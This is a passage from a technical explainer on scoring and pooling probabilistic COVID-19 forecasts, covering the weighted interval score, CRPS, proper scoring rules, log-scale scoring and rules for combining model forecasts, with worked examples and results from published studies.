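$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

$K$ is 11 for deaths and 3 for US cases. The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the multiplier $2/\alpha_k$, so each death by which the observed count falls outside an interval adds 1 to the sum, whatever the interval's level. The width of the 50% interval is multiplied by 1/4 and that of the 95% interval by 1/40.

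Bracher and colleagues, who proposed the WIS for the hubs, show that it is also an average over the individual quantiles. Each quantile has a pinball loss, also called the quantile score, which is a fraction of its distance from the outcome. If the outcome is above the quantile, the fraction is the quantile level $\tau$, and if the outcome is below, it is $1-\tau$. With $J = 2K+1$ quantiles,

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} 2\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{y\le q_j\}-\tau_j\big)(q_j-y).$$

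The table works this out for an invented forecast in the seven-quantile format for cases, with an outcome of 130.

| Quantile level | Forecast value | Distance from 130 | Fraction charged | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60 | 70 | 0.025 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 75 | 55 | 0.10 | 5.50 |
| 25% | 88 | 42 | 0.25 | 10.50 |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 0.50 | 15.00 |
| 75% | 115 | 15 | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| 90% | 135 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
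| 97.5% | 160 | 30 | 0.025 | 0.75 |

The losses add up to 45.25, and doubling this and dividing by 7 gives a WIS of 12.9. The interval formula gives the same result. The widths of the three intervals contribute 27/4 + 60/10 + 100/40 = 15.25. The outcome is 15 above the 50% interval, which adds 15, and half its distance from the median adds another 15. The sum is again 45.25, and dividing it by 3.5 gives 12.9.

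The interval version splits the score into three parts, called dispersion, underprediction and overprediction. Dispersion is the contribution of the interval widths and, apart from the division by $K+\tfrac12$, is the sharpness measure from the English study. Underprediction and overprediction are the penalties for outcomes above and below the forecast, respectively. Here dispersion is 4.4, underprediction 8.6 and overprediction 0. The three parts let an evaluator distinguish a vague forecast from a confident wrong one, which the total alone does not.

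The WIS approximates an older measure for full distributions, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

$F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. The other term jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, like the distribution function of a perfect forecast. The integral adds up the squared gap between the two curves. The WIS converges to the CRPS as the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, and 23 quantiles are enough in practice. Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the two scores for 26 flu models. The hub's quantile levels give slightly more weight to the outer intervals than the CRPS does.

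For a single-number forecast, both scores equal the absolute error, so a WIS of 12.9 is on the same scale as an error of 12.9 deaths. The CRPS can also distinguish between forecasters that a PIT histogram cannot. A formula in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) gives an average CRPS of about 0.56 for the ideal forecaster in the simulation above and about 0.80 for the climatological forecaster.

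### Proper scores and the trouble with logarithms

The argument about the 97.5% quantile is an instance of a general property. A score $S$ for which lower is better is proper if

$$E_F[S(F,Y)] \le E_F[S(G,Y)]$$

for all distributions $F$ and $G$, where $E_F$ is the average over outcomes $Y$ drawn from $F$. In words, a forecaster who believes $F$ cannot expect a better score by submitting something else. It is strictly proper if every other submission has a worse expected score. According to Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proper scores encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. The WIS is proper, although it can't distinguish two distributions that share all the submitted quantiles and differ beyond them.

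Transforming a score can break this property. Bosse and colleagues simulated an outcome whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, and scored forecasts with different standard deviations by taking the logarithm of the CRPS. The forecast with a standard deviation of 0.9 got the best expected score, so this method would give forecasters a reason to submit intervals that are too narrow. When the researchers instead took logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring, the forecast with a standard deviation of 1 scored best.

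Before the pandemic, the CDC's flu forecasting contest used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. This score is strictly proper, but it needs a probability for every possible outcome, and a hub submission contains only quantiles. An evaluator could interpolate between quantiles but would have to invent the shape of the tails beyond the 1% and 99% quantiles. Bracher and colleagues point out that with more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model will have about one outcome a week outside its 98% interval, and that these outcomes have the most influence on an average logarithmic score. The flu contest handled extreme values by setting a floor of −10 on the score, which made it improper.

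The two scores can also rank forecasts differently after a bad miss. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds needed, one with a mean of 60 and heavier tails, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. If 190 beds turn out to be needed, the logarithmic score is better for the lower forecast, which gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The WIS is better for the higher forecast, at 88.9 against 105.3. These figures come from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the slightly lower ones first printed. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the higher forecast and 118 under the lower, so the WIS ranking seems more useful here. But the WIS also penalizes thin tails less heavily, which matters for calibration.

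### Comparing models that skipped weeks

An average WIS is only comparable between models that forecast the same things, and many teams joined late, left early or skipped states. Relative WIS deals with this by comparing models two at a time. For each pair, the evaluator takes only the forecasts that both made and divides one model's mean WIS by the other's. A model's overall figure is the geometric mean of its ratios against all $M$ models, itself included:

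$$\theta_m=\left(\prod_{m'=1}^{M}\frac{\text{mean WIS of } m \text{ on shared forecasts}}{\text{mean WIS of } m' \text{ on shared forecasts}}\right)^{1/M},\qquad \text{relative WIS}_m=\frac{\theta_m}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Dividing by the baseline's figure gives the baseline a relative WIS of 1. Ray and colleagues note that if no forecasts are missing, a model's relative WIS equals its mean WIS divided by the baseline's.

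Suppose half the weeks are quiet and half belong to a wave. The baseline's mean WIS is 10 in quiet weeks and 100 in the wave. Model A's is 9 in quiet weeks, and it submits nothing during the wave. Model B's is 8 in quiet weeks and 60 in the wave. The plain averages are 9 for A, 34 for B and 55 for the baseline, which makes A look nearly four times as good as B, although B had the better mean in the quiet weeks, the only ones both forecast. Relative WIS ranks B ahead, with 0.67 against 0.83 for A.

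The adjustment restores the right order but doesn't measure how A would have done in the weeks it missed. A beat the baseline by only 10% on the weeks they shared, and its relative WIS of 0.83 comes partly from B's good performance against the baseline in a wave that A never forecast. If A would have forecast that wave badly, its relative WIS would not show it.

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, took the stricter approach of scoring every model on the same forecasts. Only 1,313 of the 2,666 state-weeks of deaths in 2021 had forecasts from all 27 eligible models, with none from the last five weeks of the year and very few from the first seven, when deaths were high. Dropping two models raised the total to 1,572. Using a common set makes the comparison clean, but it may exclude the weeks people most want to know about.

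Bosse and colleagues add that dividing by a baseline's average score makes the result improper, strictly speaking. They regard the practice as largely unproblematic.

### Good scores with poor coverage

The worked example of the narrow interval shows that a forecast can have a better interval score but worse coverage. This can happen even more easily with the full WIS, because the outer intervals are a small part of the total. For deaths, an outcome one death above the 95% interval adds only 1/11.5, or 0.09, to the WIS through that interval. A forecaster's outer intervals can therefore miss often by small amounts with almost no effect on its WIS.

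Two models in a 2016–17 flu season contest had conservative 80% intervals. One model's intervals contained every outcome, so its coverage was further from 80% than the other's, but it had the better weighted interval score (WIS), 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. The two were about equally sharp, and the other model was penalized more for outcomes outside its intervals. Two further models in the contest, with thin tails and fairly accurate centres, did comparatively well on WIS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score.

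Colonna and colleagues criticise the WIS partly because its values are hard to interpret. Their alternative, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed for judging human experts, multiplies a measure of calibration by a measure of sharpness. To measure calibration, the evaluator sorts the observed outcomes for one state into the six bins defined by the model's 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, then calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. The measure of sharpness is an information score, which shows how much more concentrated the forecast is than a uniform distribution over the range that the forecasts and the outcome span. This score has no units, which avoids the problem with raw interval widths. Since the p-value can vary by several orders of magnitude and the information score by a factor of only about three, a narrow forecast can't make up for poor calibration.

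This puts calibration first, as Gneiting's principle does, but the p-value is an unreliable measure of it. The p-value assumes that weeks are independent, whereas the evaluation used forecasts made four weeks ahead, whose errors overlap. For a miscalibrated model, it also shrinks as the record grows, so a slightly miscalibrated model with a year of forecasts can get a lower score than a much more miscalibrated one with ten weeks. Comparing models on the same set of forecasts avoids this second problem within a study, but not between studies. Reporting coverage beside the WIS and its three parts is less elegant but probably more informative.

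### Large counts and the log scale

The WIS is in units of deaths or cases, so it grows with the counts. Lopez and colleagues warn that the two are highly correlated. Bosse and colleagues measured the relationship in forecasts from the European hub, where the two-week-ahead WIS for cases rose roughly with the median forecast to the power 0.88, so a forecast for ten times as many cases typically had a score about 7.5 times as high. An average over all places and weeks therefore mostly reflects forecasts for big countries near their peaks.

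Bracher and colleagues defend scoring absolute error on the grounds that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, while percentage error would treat the two alike. The objection is that epidemics grow by multiplication. If cases double in two weeks from 1,000 to 2,000, a forecaster who expected no growth is off by 1,000 and one who expected two doublings is off by 2,000, although each misjudged the growth by one doubling.

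Bosse and colleagues propose taking logarithms of the forecast quantiles and the outcome first and then calculating the WIS. If a count starts at $y_0$ and grows at an average rate $r$ for a time $t$, it reaches $y_0e^{rt}$, and the absolute error of a forecast with growth rate $\hat r$ becomes

$$|\log \hat y-\log y| = t\,|\hat r-r|.$$

The log-scale score therefore measures the error in the growth rate, and for small errors it is also close to the percentage error. In the example, both forecasters score log 2, or 0.69.

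Scoring on the log scale changes which errors weigh most in the average. Suppose one forecast of 1,000 cases misses the start of a wave, and cases rise to 3,000. Another forecast of 100,000 misses a peak, and cases fall to 70,000. The error at the peak is 15 times as large when measured in cases, but the error at the start of the wave is about three times as large on the log scale. A health minister deciding when to act might well care more about the error at the start.

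Seven models in the European hub submitted enough forecasts between March 2021 and December 2022 for a comparison of the two scales. The models ranked mostly the same on both scales for individual forecasts, but their rankings by average score differed noticeably. The pooled forecast ranked first on both. The baseline did worse on the log scale because it often gave a sizeable probability to zero, which made its intervals very wide in relative terms.

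Zeros are the weak point of the method because zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count. The constant affects how much weight each country gets in the average. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest countries got the most weight, and when they added ten times the median count, the weights were much as they had been without logarithms. Neither the constant nor the logarithm changes coverage, because both keep numbers in order and an outcome inside an interval stays inside it.

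### Scores and decisions

A forecast can be scored by the cost of the decisions based on it. Suppose each bed that a hospital prepares costs $C$, and each patient without a bed costs $L$. With $x$ beds and a need of $Y$, the total cost is $Cx + L\max(0, Y-x)$. One more bed always costs $C$ and saves $L$ if the need exceeds $x$, so the best number of beds makes the probability of a shortage $C/L$, which is the quantile of $Y$ at level $1-C/L$. If a shortage costs 40 times as much as a bed, the hospital should plan for the 97.5% quantile, and the pinball loss at that level ranks forecasts by the total cost of following them.

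The WIS averages this loss over all the quantile levels, as if for planners with many different costs. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* that the hubs chose the weights to approximate the CRPS, with no public health decision in mind. A hospital may need the 97.5% quantile, but that is only one of the 23 quantiles in the score.

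Some decisions don't fit this form. Gerding and colleagues consider an official who must divide a fixed stock of supplies among the states. The best division under a given forecast gives every state the same quantile of its own forecast. Each state then has the same forecast probability of a shortage, and moving supplies from one state to another would not reduce the expected unmet need. The allocation score is the unmet need that results from this division, minus the unmet need that would have remained even with perfect foresight.

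Suppose the official has 10 units for two places, and the forecast leads to a division of 2 and 8. The places turn out to need 1 and 10, so 2 units of need go unmet. Even with perfect foresight, 1 unit would have gone unmet because total need was 11, so the allocation score is the difference, 1. In their example, a forecast with twice the expected need in both places leads to the same division and the same score, but an evaluator who checked coverage or WIS would find the two forecasts very different.

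Gerding and colleagues applied this to forecasts of hospital admissions made by December 20, 2021 for January 3, 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave. They assumed a stock of 15,000 units for 19,581 admissions.

| Basis for the division | Mean WIS across states | Avoidable unmet need |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select (Columbia University) | 133 | 669 |
| State populations, no forecast | – | 865 |
| Hub's pooled forecast | 159 | 873 |
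| USC-SI_kJalpha (University of Southern California) | 91 | 995 |
| Hub's baseline | 170 | 1,175 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky (Johns Hopkins) | 102 | 1,358 |

The Johns Hopkins model had a better WIS than Columbia's, and its wide intervals contained the outcome more often. Columbia's forecasts were too low nearly everywhere, but by similar proportions, so using them to divide supplies among states would have matched the real need more closely. The Johns Hopkins forecasts would have sent surplus supplies to Pennsylvania and Michigan and left Florida and California short.

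Over 13 weeks, the two scores ranked nine models in broadly similar order. The hub's pooled forecast had the lowest avoidable unmet need, averaging 389 units compared with 464 for allocating by population. No individual model did better than allocating by population, which needs no forecast.

This hypothetical exercise assumes that each admission needs one unit and ignores fairness between states. Its results also depend on the size of the stock, since the division hardly matters when supplies are plentiful or far too small. Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the distributions between and beyond the submitted quantiles, and the comparison is improper because the teams didn't know they would be scored this way. A hub could avoid both problems by announcing the rule in advance and collecting each team's proposed allocations along with its forecasts.

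## How does the pooling rule change the width and coverage of intervals?

A hub that receives forecasts from 20 models must combine 20 values for each quantile into one. Almost any pooling rule gives similar results when the models agree, but the choice of rule can double the width of an interval when they disagree.

### Averaging values or averaging probabilities

Each component forecast can be drawn as a rising curve, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the probability of that many deaths or fewer on the vertical axis. A hub can average these curves vertically or horizontally.

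Quantile averaging works horizontally. At each quantile level $\tau$, the hub averages the values $q_{i,\tau}$ that the $N$ component forecasts give:

$$q^{\text{avg}}_\tau=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,q_{i,\tau}.$$

The weights $w_i$ are positive, add up to 1 and in the simplest case all equal $1/N$. With equal weights, if one model's 97.5% quantile is 150 deaths and another's is 250, the pooled quantile is 200. The method is also called the Vincent average because psychologists have combined measurements from different people this way since a 1912 paper by Vincent.

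The linear pool works vertically. For each number of deaths $x$, the hub averages the probabilities that the component forecasts $F_i$ give to $x$ deaths or fewer:

$$F^{\text{LP}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,F_i(x).$$

If one model gives a 90% chance of at most 200 deaths and another gives 60%, averaging them gives a pooled chance of 75%. Drawing an outcome from the pooled forecast is the same as picking one of the two models at random and drawing from its forecast.

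The linear pool needs each forecast's full distribution, but hub files contain only quantiles. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, joined neighbouring quantiles of US death forecasts with straight lines and ended each tail a short distance beyond the outermost quantile. Quantile averaging doesn't require such assumptions, which is a practical reason for a hub to prefer it.

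The median ensemble replaces the average by the middle value:

$$q^{\text{med}}_\tau=\operatorname{median}(q_{1,\tau},\dots,q_{N,\tau}).$$

For an odd number of forecasts, the horizontal and vertical medians are the same, because the middle curve is the same whether one reads across or up. For an even number, they can differ. With only two forecasts, for example, the median is the average, so the horizontal median is the quantile average and the vertical median is the linear pool.

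Trimmed pools lie between an average and a median. To trim a linear pool, the hub sorts the $N$ probabilities at each $x$ from lowest to highest, drops $t$ of them at each end and averages the rest:

$$F^{\text{trim}}(x)=\frac{1}{N-2t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{N-t}F_{(i)}(x),$$

where $F_{(i)}(x)$ is the $i$-th lowest probability. This is exterior trimming, which narrows the pool. Interior trimming drops the middle probabilities instead and widens it. The median is exterior trimming taken as far as it will go.

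A hub can also trim interval ends directly. Taylor and Taylor (2022) compared several such rules in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*. The invented example below applies them to five 95% intervals for the same week: 85–120, 90–130, 70–135, 100–150 and 40–400. Each trimming rule drops the fewest values possible.

| Rule | What the hub drops before averaging | Pooled 95% interval |
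|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing | 77–187 |
| Median | All but the middle value at each end | 85–135 |
| Symmetric trimming | Highest and lowest value at each end | 82–138 |
| Exterior trimming | Lowest lower end, highest upper end | 86–134 |
| Interior trimming | Highest lower end, lowest upper end | 71–204 |
| Envelope | All but the lowest lower end and the highest upper end | 40–400 |

Symmetric trimming guards against outliers. Exterior trimming suits forecasters whose intervals tend to be too wide, and interior trimming suits those whose intervals tend to be too narrow. Exterior trimming can leave an interval's lower end above its upper end. When that happened, Taylor and Taylor replaced both ends with their average, which gives an interval of zero width.

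### Two forecasts, two pools

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between pooling rules with two normal forecasts. One has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, giving a 95% interval of about 80–120, and the other has mean 120 and standard deviation 5, giving an interval of about 110–130.

Averaging the quantiles of normal distributions gives another normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the originals. The quantile average therefore has mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5. The linear pool also has mean 110, but it has two humps, one near each forecast's centre, with a dip between them. Its variance is

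$$\sigma^2_{\text{LP}}=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{mean of the variances}}+\underbrace{\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu_{\text{LP}})^2}_{\text{variance of the means}},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of component $i$, and $\mu_{\text{LP}}$ is the mean of the pool. Here that is (100 + 25)/2 + 100 = 162.5, which makes the standard deviation 12.7.

| Pooling rule | Median | Standard deviation | 50% interval | 95% interval |
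|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 110 | 7.5 | 105–115 | 95–125 |
| Linear pool | 113 | 12.7 | 100–120 | 84–128 |

The linear pool's 95% interval is about one and a half times as wide as the quantile average's, and its 50% interval is twice as wide. The linear pool's 95% interval is also wider than either forecaster's own. The width of the quantile average's interval is exactly the average of the two forecasters' widths.

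Quantile averaging can never give a larger variance than the linear pool with the same weights. To see why, pick a probability level at random and read off every component's value at that level. The average of these values is a random draw from the quantile average. The standard deviation of an average of several quantities is at most the average of their standard deviations, so

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}}\le\sum_i w_i\sigma_i.$$

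The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so $\sigma^2_{\text{avg}}$ is at most the first term of the linear pool's variance. The second term, the variance of the means, can only widen the gap. In the example, the variances are 56.25 and 162.5, a difference of 106.25. Disagreement about the mean accounts for 100 of this difference, and disagreement about the standard deviation accounts for 6.25.

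A smaller variance usually means narrower intervals. Taylor and Meng show that this is guaranteed for intervals around the median when the components have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same spread, and their centres are placed symmetrically around their average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) measures spread in other ways and constructs cases in which the linear pool is the tighter of the two, but describes them as untypical in practice.

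### Why pooling calibrated forecasts gives intervals that are too wide

Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a linear pool of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to any number of forecasts and showed that the pool is always underconfident.

Their proof uses the PIT, the forecast probability of the observed number or anything lower. Call its value $Z_i$ for component $i$. The linear pool averages probabilities, so its own value is the average of the components':

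$$Z=\sum_i w_iZ_i.$$

If the components are calibrated, each $Z_i$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12. Their average has a smaller variance unless they are always equal. The pool's values therefore cluster in the middle, giving the humped histogram of an underconfident forecaster. An outcome lands in the top 2.5% of the pool only if the $Z_i$ average above 0.975, and an outcome that is very extreme under one forecast is often only mildly so under another.

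Suppose next week's deaths in a state will differ from their usual level by the sum of three independent amounts, each with a standard deviation of 10. One forecaster knows the first amount, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each gives a normal forecast centred on what they know, with a standard deviation of 14.1 for the two amounts they don't know. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If a hub combines the two forecasts in a linear pool, the pool's 95% intervals will contain about 98.5% of outcomes and its 50% intervals about 62%.

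Quantile averaging does better here but is still underconfident. The errors of the averaged centre have a standard deviation of 12.2, but the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 14.1, so its 95% intervals contain 97.6% of outcomes and its 50% intervals 56%. Someone with both forecasters' information would add the two amounts and state a standard deviation of 10, which would give calibrated and much narrower intervals. Gneiting and Ranjan describe this pooling of information as the theoretical ideal. It is seldom possible, because the data are too large or confidential, or because experts can't say exactly what their opinions are based on.

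The same arithmetic helps when the components are overconfident. Their values of $Z_i$ then pile up near 0 and 1 and have a variance above 1/12, and averaging brings the variance down towards 1/12. Gneiting and Ranjan think this explains much of the linear pool's success in practice, since real component forecasts are often too narrow. But the amount of widening depends on how much the forecasts disagree, which need not match how overconfident they are. And if every component is too wide, no choice of weights can make the linear pool narrow enough.

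Flu forecasters faced this problem before the pandemic, when teams in the CDC's contest submitted probabilities for ranges of values and a group of them combined theirs in a linear pool. In *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza*, Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues (2022) applied a correction to the pooled probabilities of 27 models. The correction, which Ranjan and Gneiting proposed in 2010, passes the pool's cumulative probability through a curve with two adjustable parameters, and can move probability towards the centre or into the tails. The corrected pool had better average logarithmic scores than the plain one in all three test seasons, but a hub needs data from past seasons to set the parameters.

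### How averaging can raise coverage without widening

When a hub averages the quantiles of overconfident forecasts, the pooled intervals are only as wide as the average component interval. They can still contain the outcome far more often, because the centre of the pooled forecast is more accurate than the individual centres.

Suppose five forecasters' central estimates have normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma=10$ deaths, but each forecaster states a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $s=5$. Each 95% interval then extends $1.96\times5=9.8$ deaths either side of its centre and has a 67% chance of containing the outcome.

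The quantile average is a normal distribution with standard deviation 5, centred on the average of the five estimates. Its interval also extends 9.8 either side. If every pair of forecasters' errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error of an average of $N$ estimates is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Big(N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big)=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The first bracket sums $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances. With five forecasters and independent errors, the variance is 100/5 = 20, the standard deviation is 4.5, and the chance of an error below 9.8 is 97%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 80 + 4 = 84, the standard deviation is 9.2, and the chance falls to 71%.

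| Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of the average's error (5 forecasters) | Coverage of pooled 95% interval (5 forecasters) | Coverage with an unlimited number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 97% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 88% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 79% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 71% | 73% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 67% | 67% |

The last column shows that recruiting more teams that make the same mistakes helps little. Extra forecasters reduce only the second term of the variance, $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/N$, and leave the shared part, $\rho\sigma^2$, unchanged. In this example, no number of forecasters can bring coverage up to 95% if the correlation is above 0.25.

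The linear pool also fails to correct for shared errors, because it widens only as far as the forecasters disagree. The average variance between the five centres is $(1-\rho)\sigma^2(N-1)/N$, which is 80 if the errors are independent and 16 if their correlation is 0.8. Adding the stated variance of 25 gives the pool a typical standard deviation of about 10 with independent errors and about 6 with correlated errors. With independent errors, its 95% intervals contain more than 99% of outcomes, although the quantile average was already wide enough. With correlated errors, they contain roughly 80%, because the average's error has a standard deviation of 9.2. If all the forecasters miss the same new variant, their forecasts will agree closely and all be wrong, and the spread between them will not reveal the error.

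COVID-19 models are likely to make correlated errors because all the teams worked from much the same published counts, and about half of those in Taylor and Meng's data used compartmental models, which simulate the flow of people from susceptible to infected to recovered. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that some of the US hub's component forecasts were so similar that they probably added little new information, and that the hub's pooling rules did not account for this similarity. They suggest grouping similar models and using one representative forecast for each group.

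### Outliers and the switch to medians

The discussion so far has assumed that every forecaster is sensible. A hub open to anyone also receives forecasts distorted by software errors, mistaken assumptions or a faulty data point that the forecaster didn't question, and these can be wrong by a factor of 100.

Suppose 19 models put the median for a state's weekly deaths near 100 and the 97.5% quantile near 200, while a twentieth puts them at 15,000 and 20,000. The quantile average then has a median of (1,900 + 15,000)/20 = 845 and a 97.5% quantile of 1,190, so the whole forecast is useless. The linear pool's median rises only to about the 53% quantile of the 19 models, because they still supply 95% of its probability. But the outlier supplies the other 5%, so the top 2.5% of the pool is the upper half of the outlier's forecast, and the pool's 97.5% quantile is 15,000. The median ensemble hardly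 changes, and it would take about ten such outliers to make it useless.

Something like this happened in the US hub's forecasts for Ohio in February 2021, after the state reported its backlog of deaths all at once. Ray and colleagues found that the mean and median ensembles scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly, generally because one component submitted an extreme forecast. In the European hub's forecasts of deaths from May 2021 to March 2022, the mean ensemble's average WIS was about 666 worse than the median's, a gap that only enormous errors could produce.

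Until late July 2020, the US hub averaged quantiles. To protect the average, the staff compared each forecast with the recorded deaths by eye and left out those that looked wrong, according to Taylor and Taylor. The hub then switched to the median and dropped the visual check, keeping only its formal rules against impossible forecasts. The European hub also began with an average and switched to the median in July 2021.

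The case for the median was not yet clear in an early study, *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020), which used forecasts of cumulative US deaths made up to mid-August 2020. Despite outlying forecasts for New York and Florida, the simple average did well in the places with the most deaths, while the median and some trimmed averages did better elsewhere.

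Their 2022 study, which used almost 18 months of forecasts, found a clearer advantage for the median. Its WIS was about 7% better than the mean's for weekly deaths and 43% better for cumulative deaths, where its score on the 95% interval alone was 65% better. The gap is probably larger for cumulative deaths because a running total changes by only a few per cent in a week. Sensible intervals are therefore very narrow compared with the total, and a model that starts from the wrong total can miss by many times their width.

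### What a median costs

The median resists extreme values, but this is also a weakness because its interval does not reflect how far apart the component forecasts are. Take five models that each state a standard deviation of 5. If their centres are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the median ensemble is exactly the middle model, with a 95% interval of about 90 to 110. If the centres are 50, 75, 100, 150 and 250, the median ensemble gives the same interval, although the models now disagree about whether the epidemic is rapidly shrinking or rapidly growing. A linear pool of this second set would have a 95% interval of about 44 to 256.

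Quantile averaging produces intervals with the average width of the component models' intervals, so they don't widen when the models' centres disagree. Ray and colleagues found that the 95% intervals of the hub's median ensemble usually ranked near the middle of the components' by width. This protects the pooled forecast from models with extremely narrow or wide intervals, but if most teams are overconfident, the pooled intervals will be too narrow as well. Ray and colleagues point out that a linear pool would have grown more uncertain whenever the models disagreed, but a hub using one would have needed a way to screen out extreme forecasts first.

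Such screening is hard to automate. At the start of some waves, only one or two models predicted the growth, and their forecasts looked just like errors when they were submitted. The median discounts correct outliers and errors equally.

The median forecast also tends to be lower than the mean. In Ray and colleagues' comparison, fewer outcomes fell at or below the median's quantiles than the mean's. This is expected when high forecasts can be several times the typical value but low ones cannot go below zero, because the high ones pull the mean up. For cases, where the pooled forecasts were already too low, the median was less well calibrated than the mean. For deaths, neither was consistently better.

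### Which rule scored best on US deaths

Taylor and Meng compared the rules over 74 weeks of US death forecasts, up to January 2022, for the nation, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They averaged the WIS over the four horizons. The table also includes a compromise they call angular averaging, which averages the curves along a slanted line. A horizontal line would give quantile averaging, and a vertical line would give the linear pool. They chose the angle for each place from past scores.

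| Pooling rule (equal weights) | National deaths | 17 states with most deaths | All 52 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 897 | 80.1 | 55.5 |
| Linear pool | 949 | 69.2 | 52.6 |
| Angular averaging | 903 | 68.5 | 51.5 |
| Median | 914 | 68.1 | 51.5 |
| Linear pool, exterior trimming | 896 | 67.0 | 50.7 |

Quantile averaging did better than the linear pool for national forecasts but worse for state forecasts. The two pools have the same mean, so the difference must come from the spread and shape of the forecasts. The state results are consistent with the effect of outliers, because one extreme forecast distorts an entire quantile average but only the tails of a linear pool. The linear pool did worse than quantile averaging only at the highest quantiles, where a single extreme forecast would distort it most.

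Taylor and Meng found that the best rule overall was a linear pool that left out the forecasts with the highest and lowest means. They chose the share to trim based on past performance. The median needed no tuning and came close, and for the states with the most deaths it was better than untrimmed averaging of either probabilities or quantiles. The differences in WIS were only a few per cent, and they do not show which rule's intervals contained the outcome as often as stated.

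### What does disagreement between models mean?

Evidence from other fields is also mixed. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both rules on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident, which they attributed partly to the shape of the distribution it produces. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites a study by the economist Busetti in which quantile averaging also did better when the component forecasts had large biases. But Roger Cooke and colleagues found linear pooling noticeably more accurate for experts' judgements in many fields, and warned that quantile averaging understates uncertainty. Taylor and Meng report studies of electricity prices that favour each rule.

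Howerton and colleagues argue that a hub with no record of past accuracy should choose its pooling rule according to why the models disagree. If each model is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, the differences between them are like sampling error, and the hub should reduce them by averaging quantiles. If the models represent different possible futures, only one of which will come true, their disagreement is part of the uncertainty, and the hub should keep it by using a linear pool.

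The researchers tested this with a simulated year-long epidemic in a population of 1,000. Four models assumed different transmission rates. Two assumed that immunity wanes, so people can catch the disease again, and the other two assumed that it lasts. The researchers generated outcomes under ten scenarios for the true epidemic and scored both pools with the CRPS.

Total cases in the year cannot exceed 1,000 if immunity does not wane, but if it does, an epidemic that persists produces 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept both possibilities in its forecast. The quantile average put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, which was unlikely under either assumption. The linear pool scored better for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

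Waning hardly affects the largest weekly number of cases, because the first wave peaks before anyone loses immunity. For this target, the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates, the case that most resembles sampling error. The better rule for the same four models therefore depended on what the hub wanted to predict.

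For the weekly peak, adding a fifth model with a much higher transmission rate shifted both pools towards that outlier and widened the linear pool. Dropping the highest and lowest probabilities improved the linear pool for 69% of outcomes, but quantile averaging was still the best choice for most of them.

The argument has two weaknesses as a guide for a real hub. First, real models usually differ for both reasons at once, and the people running the hub may not know the models' assumptions well enough to separate the two, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the simulated truth always lay within the range the models covered, so the test did not include errors that all the models share. When models share an error, they disagree too little for the linear pool to widen its intervals enough, as in the example of the five forecasters.

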